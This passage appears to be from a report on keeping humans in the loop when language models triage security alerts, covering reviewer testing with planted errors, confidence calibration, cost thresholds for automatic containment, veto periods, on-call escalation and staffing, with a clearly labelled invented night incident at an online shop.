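A SOC can test its reviewers as Bono did, by occasionally giving them a verdict it knows is wrong. Ghanem recommends tracking how many of these a reviewer catches, and comparing how often the reviewer overrules the model with how often the model is wrong. If a model gets 10% of its verdicts wrong and an analyst rejects 1% of all verdicts, the analyst is correcting at most a tenth of the errors.

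Testing reviewers with planted flaws is rare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents at AI companies, then counting the ones that both automatic monitors and people miss. It reports that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors pass on.

Measuring how often an analyst catches the model's mistakes takes many test cases. If an analyst catches about 54% of 25 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. With 100 errors, the range narrows to about 44% to 64%. A team could reach 100 sooner by pooling its analysts' results, but it would learn less about each analyst. The planted errors also need convincing explanations in the model's usual style, and someone has to withdraw them before an analyst acts on one and locks a real account.

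Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which people stopped checking automation that was reliably right and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. There is no direct evidence that planting errors in a SOC's queue helps analysts catch the model's real errors.

### Blind samples of dismissed alerts

If analysts can't review every dismissal, they can investigate a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts. Microsoft's trial suggests that if they saw the verdicts, they would miss nearly half of the errors in the sample.

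It would also take a fairly large sample. In the earlier example, five of the 950 dismissals were attacks. A sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 85% of the time, whereas the earlier sample of 50 would usually include none. At the trial's unaided error rates, analysts would flag about 104 harmless alerts in the 300, along with the one or two real attacks. The SOC would therefore have to investigate each flagged alert again, more thoroughly, before counting its dismissal as a mistake by the model.

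A SOC could get more from the same review effort by sampling heavily from alerts where an error would do the most harm, such as those involving administrators' accounts, and lightly from the rest. It would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Ghanem's hypothesis that sampling catches more errors than approving every item is still untested, and there is no evidence yet from a working SOC.

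### Training

Teaching people about automation bias is the easiest remedy to arrange, but it doesn't eliminate the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, and those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. Because only half of their cases had errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

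All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. Experience also offers only partial protection. In the mammography study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than beginners did, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

Trained people may need a prompt when they make a decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 similarly trained doctors six cases with three planted errors. Doctors who saw the model's recommendations along with its general accuracy and a colour-coded warning for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The warning was based on the average of three language models from different families, so a SOC copying it would have to run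 several models on each alert. No comparable trial has tested training or warnings on security analysts.

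## Getting human approval in time during an attack

Training and warnings help a reviewer only if there is time for a review, and a fast attack may leave only a few minutes. A security operations center (SOC) can often make a decision in that time. For cases where it can't, it can decide in advance what its software should do until someone responds.

### Where the minutes go

The model usually accounts for little of the delay. AIDA, the group of agents that Tsegai and colleagues built, took 12.7 seconds per alert with GPT-4.1. The system Huynh and colleagues tested took about 33 seconds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a laptop processor. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), Cisco's 8-billion-parameter model was the slowest, but it needed less than two minutes for each five-minute block of logs.

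*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that took 175 seconds on an average review and wrote only about 740 tokens. It spent most of that time on searches that ran one after another, so running some of them in parallel would save more time than using a faster model.

Human approval typically takes most of the response time, according to the paper on retrieval. The table compares an ordinary approval queue with an urgent path that still requires human approval.

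| Step | Ordinary queue | Urgent path |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises the alert | 4 min 20 s | 3 s |
| Model investigates | 33 s | 33 s |
| Alert waits for a person | 23 min | 2 min |
| Person reads the report | 2 min 30 s | 30 s |
| Person checks and decides | 5 min | 3 min |
| Software acts | 1 min | 10 s |
| Total | about 36 min | about 6 min |

The times for raising the alert come from Canale, whose simulated detector took a median of 260 seconds when it processed logs in five-minute batches and 3 seconds when it processed them as they arrived. The 23-minute wait is the median in Prophet Security's survey, and the reading times are for reports of 600 and 120 words. The rest are assumptions. CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes falls between the two totals.

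Three minutes is too short for a full investigation. In a CrowdStrike study, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) put the time an analyst spends reviewing one detection at about an hour. The person approving an urgent action has to decide only whether to contain the threat now and investigate afterwards.

Canale's simulation gives a rough estimate of how much human review delays containment. The median time to containment was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert, and 8.9 minutes when software immediately isolated anything the model classified as malicious with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. The automatic policy needed six reviews a day instead of 76, but two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an outage. Canale chose the review delays to match working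 hours, so a SOC without a night shift would take longer than 28.7 minutes.

### When to act before anyone answers

The earlier test of whether waiting pays also gives a threshold for acting first. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *D* the extra harm the attacker does if the SOC waits, and *C* the harm of containing something innocent. With a reviewer who corrects every mistake, waiting costs *p* × *D* on average and acting first costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, so acting first is better when

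*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

For example, an attack might do $50,000 of extra damage while the system waits for approval. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $2,000, acting before approval costs less on average when the chance of an attack is above 2,000 / 52,000, or about 4%. If wrongly stopping a payment server costs $500,000, that threshold is 500,000 / 550,000, or about 91%. At a 30% chance of an attack, waiting costs $15,000 on average in both cases. Acting before approval costs an average of $1,400 for the laptop and $350,000 for the server.

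A narrower action can have a much lower threshold. Blocking only the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses might cost $20,000 if the alert is false, which lowers the threshold to 29%.

A SOC can also wait for approval more often if its analysts reply faster. If damage builds up at $5,000 a minute, a *D* of $50,000 corresponds to a ten-minute wait. With an analyst who replies in two minutes, *D* falls to $10,000, and the thresholds rise to 17% for the laptop and 98% for the server.

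Waiting is less useful when the reviewer is unreliable. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts corrected 46% of the planted false "malicious" verdicts. Waiting for a reviewer like that would prevent 46% of *C* on average, so the payment server's threshold drops from 91% to 82%.

The rule also assumes that an analyst who confirmed the attack would take the same action. If the analyst would have blocked one connection and kept the server running, stopping the server first does avoidable harm even when the attack is real.

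### Finding a value for *p*

The model's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of *p*, because a language model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text. Vandeventer and colleagues, who are promoting a different kind of model, argue that a language model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right.

In Canale's results, every fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because all its training examples did. Under the thresholds above, a SOC that used 0.9 as *p* would isolate every laptop the model classified as malicious and never stop a payment server, whatever the evidence. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found less uniform but still large errors when three models judged whether code was secure. Their stated confidence differed from their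 accuracy by about 25 to 48 percentage points on average.

Software can instead read the probability that the model assigns internally to the word "malicious". Khanna's team found that this fails when the model reasons before answering. The reasoning usually already contains the conclusion, so the model gives the final word a probability close to 100% whether the verdict is right or wrong.

They therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate the chance that the verdict was correct. Both models had 30 billion parameters and learned from real alerts that analysts had labelled. Without this training, the second model's confidence barely varied, and no verdicts passed the cut-off.

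The trained version worked much better, but its "benign" verdicts were less accurate on later alerts. The researchers set a cut-off at which 98% of these verdicts were right, the level at which analysts were comfortable closing alerts automatically. On the next week's alerts, only 90.8% were right, so the share of wrong closures more than quadrupled. Confident "malicious" verdicts were 98.9% right, close to the 99% target.

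Most SOCs could not use even 98.9% as *p*, because that figure depends on the share of alerts that are attacks. About 61% of the test alerts were attacks, judging by the results published for a sample of them. If 1% had been attacks and the error rates had stayed the same, only about 37% of the confident "malicious" verdicts would have been right. A 37% chance of being right would justify isolating a laptop but not stopping the payment server.

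In January 2026, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the same formula to a cheaper decision, whether to pass an alert to a person for investigation. They counted a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. Two statistical classifiers, neither of them a language model, scored records of network traffic, and fixed rules stood in for analysts:

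| Rule for escalating | Classifier | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 50% | Logistic regression | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Score of at least 70% | Logistic regression | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Corrected score of at least 9% | Logistic regression | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Score of at least 50% | Random forest | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Score of at least 70% | Random forest | 27,509 | 7,681 |
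| Corrected score of at least 9% | Random forest | 77 | 18,007 |

The 70% rule represents an analyst who sees an unadjusted score and wants to be fairly sure before escalating. The 9% rule uses scores that the researchers adjusted to match how often such records were attacks. Compared with the 50% rule, the 9% rule reduced the weighted penalty for errors by 83% for one classifier and 93% for the other.

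Most of that gain may come from the lower threshold, since a SOC will miss fewer attacks if it escalates more alerts. The study changed the threshold and the scores together, so it can't show how much the correction contributed. Its safety rule for escalating uncertain alerts covered scores from 45% to 55%, which were already above the threshold. The test involved no people, so it also can't show how analysts would react to a better display.

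A SOC can get a more useful *p* by counting how many of the model's past recommendations involved real attacks. If the model has recommended isolating a laptop 200 times and 20 of those cases were attacks, *p* is about 10%, with a plausible range of 7% to 15%. The whole range is above the 4% threshold, so the software can act first. For the payment server, even 180 attacks in 200 cases would give a range of 85% to 93%, which includes the 91% threshold, so the count wouldn't settle whether the software should act first. A rough estimate is enough for actions that cause little disruption, but most SOCs will never have enough past cases to justify automating highly disruptive ones, which is a good reason to leave those to a person.

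### Approving actions in advance

A manager can approve a class of actions before an attack, as in Ghanem's envelope. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* describes a product that sets a separate approval rule for each group of devices. The business-compromise system decides most cases automatically but has a human review a subset of managed accounts, where a false positive would do the most damage to a real business.

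Written rules can require an action as well as permit one. *SOCpilot* (2026) checks a language model's response plan against such rules. One requires containment when there is strong evidence of a reverse shell, in which a compromised computer connects out to the attacker and accepts commands. The rule is narrow because ordinary administrative commands can look similar. Other rules require recorded approval for disruptive steps and require that evidence be collected before anyone restores a computer. If a plan includes restoring a computer without approval, the checker removes that step.

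Advance approval fails when the list goes out of date, so each entry needs an owner and a review date. The list can also be too short. Ghanem accepts that if an action falls outside the envelope and can't wait for approval, the machine may not take it at all.

### Containment that expires, and time for a veto

With expiring containment, the software acts at once and starts a timer. If an analyst confirms the threat, the containment stays. Otherwise the software lifts it when the timer runs out. This limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices, which lowers *C* and makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

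If nobody answers before the time limit, containment ends and a real attacker is released, so the limit should be comfortably longer than analysts usually take to reply. A team that answers 95% of calls within 20 minutes might choose an hour. The software can call again before the hour is up and renew the containment if nobody has looked at the case. With repeated renewal, however, a machine contained by mistake could stay contained indefinitely, so renewal suits a laptop better than a server.

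With a veto period, the software announces an action, such as blocking a connection, and carries it out after a delay of, say, three minutes unless someone objects. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead, whereas under human validation it would not. A veto period works best when three more minutes of attack would be tolerable and a wrong action would do moderate harm.

If nobody is watching, a veto period only delays the automatic response and gives the attacker three more minutes. The SOC can check whether anyone is watching by counting vetoes. If 40% of the announced actions turn out to be mistakes and nobody has ever vetoed one, the veto period offers no real protection.

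The SOC must confirm that containment took effect, whichever method it uses. Huynh's team records the administrator's decision separately from the result, because a firewall can fail to apply an approved action.

### Reaching a person

The threshold rule sets when the software may act before a person approves. The software sends alerts that fall between this threshold and a second, lower one to an analyst, and closes those below the lower one. The thresholds can drift, as the 98% cut-off did within a week. A low threshold can also send analysts dozens of related alerts just when an attack needs their full attention. Grouping alerts that share a computer or an account reduces this problem.

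The software should also have a time limit, and call someone else if the on-call analyst hasn't replied in two minutes. If two people each answered in time on 80% of calls, and their failures were independent, both would miss about one call in 25. The real figure is probably worse, since both are likely to be asleep at the same hour and may depend on the same phone network.

An analyst who answers the phone also needs the authority to act and a way to log in. Logging in may be impossible if the software has just locked the system that controls logins. Ghanem recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for a decision, tracking the length of the queue, and holding drills that measure how long it takes to stop the automation. A SOC would learn more by holding these drills in the middle of the night than during the afternoon.

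### When nobody answers

Systems that control AI agents often refuse an action if approval doesn't arrive. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for such systems, recommends this. Refusing makes sense when an agent tries to delete a file, because the file is kept. But when the action would contain an attack, refusing it leaves the attacker free to continue.

The specification also limits how many paused actions can accumulate, and refuses any beyond that limit. An attack on forty computers could reach the limit when the SOC most needed to isolate them.

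*Faramesh* (2026), a related design, has a feature that would suit containment better. After a person approves an action, the software checks it again against the current rules and circumstances before carrying it out. This matters because, in the ten minutes before an analyst replies, a colleague may have moved an important service onto the computer to be contained.

According to Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365*, the software by default removes malicious emails only after the security team approves. Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, reports that this is still the default, but that organisations can now choose automatic removal for some groups of messages. The threshold rule would usually favour automatic removal here, because restoring a wrongly deleted message is easy and an employee may open a malicious one at any moment.

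The right default can change the longer a request goes unanswered. At first, *D* covers a few minutes of damage. Once everyone on the on-call list has been tried and no one has answered, it covers everything the attacker might do before morning. If that came to $1 million, the threshold for stopping the payment server would fall from 91% to 33%. If a narrower block were already limiting the damage, the threshold would rise again. A SOC should work through these cases in advance and write down the default for each action, including who accepts the risk.

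### How many people it takes

AIDA sent 18.4% of the test alerts to analysts. For a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, that would mean 1,840 reviews, or 153 hours of work at five minutes each. But 18% of the test alerts were attacks, and most of the escalations were correct. The table instead assumes 1% of alerts are attacks and AIDA's error rates stay the same.

| | Alerts a day | Share escalated in the test | Sent to a person |
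|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 218 of 225 | 97 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 12 of 1,022 | 116 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 213 |

That is about 18 hours of work a day. About 46% of the escalations would be real attacks, which is well above the laptop's threshold and well below the payment server's. AIDA would also dismiss three attacks a day without anyone seeing them.

The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. In AIDA's second test, only two of 317 harmless alerts reached a person. At that rate, the work would fall to about 13 hours. If one alert in ten thousand were an attack, people would still receive about 118 alerts a day, nearly all false. If each review took the hour that Khanna's team reports, 213 reviews would occupy about 27 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

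Having enough hours does not guarantee quick answers. One analyst on duty around the clock would be busy 74% of the time. If alerts arrive at random and reviews vary around an average of *S* minutes, a standard formula gives the average wait as

*W* = *u* × *S* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the analyst is busy. With *u* at 0.74 and *S* at five minutes, the wait is about 14 minutes. A second analyst would cut it to under a minute. Each round-the-clock post takes about five employees once the SOC allows for weekends and leave, so the second post is expensive. Attacks also produce alerts in bursts, which makes the waits longer than the formula predicts.

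A smaller team can keep two queues. Alerts trigger a phone call if a delay would be harmful, and the others wait until someone is free. The team then needs enough staff to handle the urgent alerts at night and all alerts during the day.

The system also needs enough capacity to keep up with the alerts. At 12.7 seconds per alert, 10,000 alerts a day take 35 hours of processing, so it must handle at least two at a time. At the 33 seconds that Huynh's team measured, it would need four machines, with more in reserve for bursts.

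### One night at an online shop

The following incident is invented. An online shop takes orders through the night but has no night shift in its SOC. One analyst is on call, with another as backup. The shop uses the earlier figure of $50,000 for the harm from waiting and has agreed on these rules:

| Action | Threshold | Before anyone answers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a staff laptop | 4% | Software acts at once, for an hour | Software renews the isolation until morning |
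| Block the payment server's connections to unfamiliar addresses | 29% | Software acts after a three-minute veto period | Block stays in place |
| Stop the payment server | 91% | Software waits | Server keeps running, and software calls the duty manager |

At 02:10 a warehouse supervisor's laptop starts a remote-control program and tries the supervisor's password on eleven other computers. Detection software raises an alert within seconds.

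At 02:11 the model recommends isolating the laptop. In the SOC's records, 30 of the last 100 such recommendations involved real attacks, so *p* is about 30%. The software isolates the laptop, sets the isolation to expire at 03:11 and calls the on-call analyst.

At 02:12 a second alert arrives. The payment server, one of the eleven computers, has started sending a large amount of data to an address it has never contacted.

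At 02:13 the model recommends stopping the server, with a confidence score of 0.95. The software ignores this score and estimates *p* from earlier alerts instead. Of 20 alerts with the same combination of signs, 12 were attacks, so *p* is about 60%. That is too low for stopping the server but high enough for the narrower block, so the software announces the block and starts the veto period.

The on-call analyst's phone is on silent. At 02:15 the software calls the backup, who is still looking for a laptop when the veto period ends at 02:16. The software then blocks the unfamiliar connections. Customers can still pay because the bank's addresses are on the permitted list.

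At 02:17 the backup analyst opens the report. It shows the evidence and what the model hasn't checked, including who owns the unfamiliar address, and hides the recommendation until the analyst has recorded a judgement. By 02:20 the analyst has found that the address belongs to the shop's new backup provider, whose first full copy was due that night. The server's log shows that the login attempt from the laptop failed.

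At 02:22 the analyst lifts the block, and the copy resumes after a six-minute interruption. If the software had followed the model's advice at 02:13, the shop would have stopped taking payments because of a routine backup.

The supervisor isn't at work, and the remote-control program on the laptop came from an email attachment opened that afternoon. The analyst therefore confirms the laptop's isolation at 02:24 so that it won't expire. If isolating the laptop had also required prior approval, the intruder would have had another 13 minutes to try passwords. At 02:25 the analyst locks the supervisor's account, since the intruder still has the password and could use it from another computer.

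At 08:30 the day team adds the backup provider's address to the records the model can search. The team also changes the count for the server alert from 12 attacks in 20 to 12 in 21, and sets both on-call phones to ring even in silent mode.
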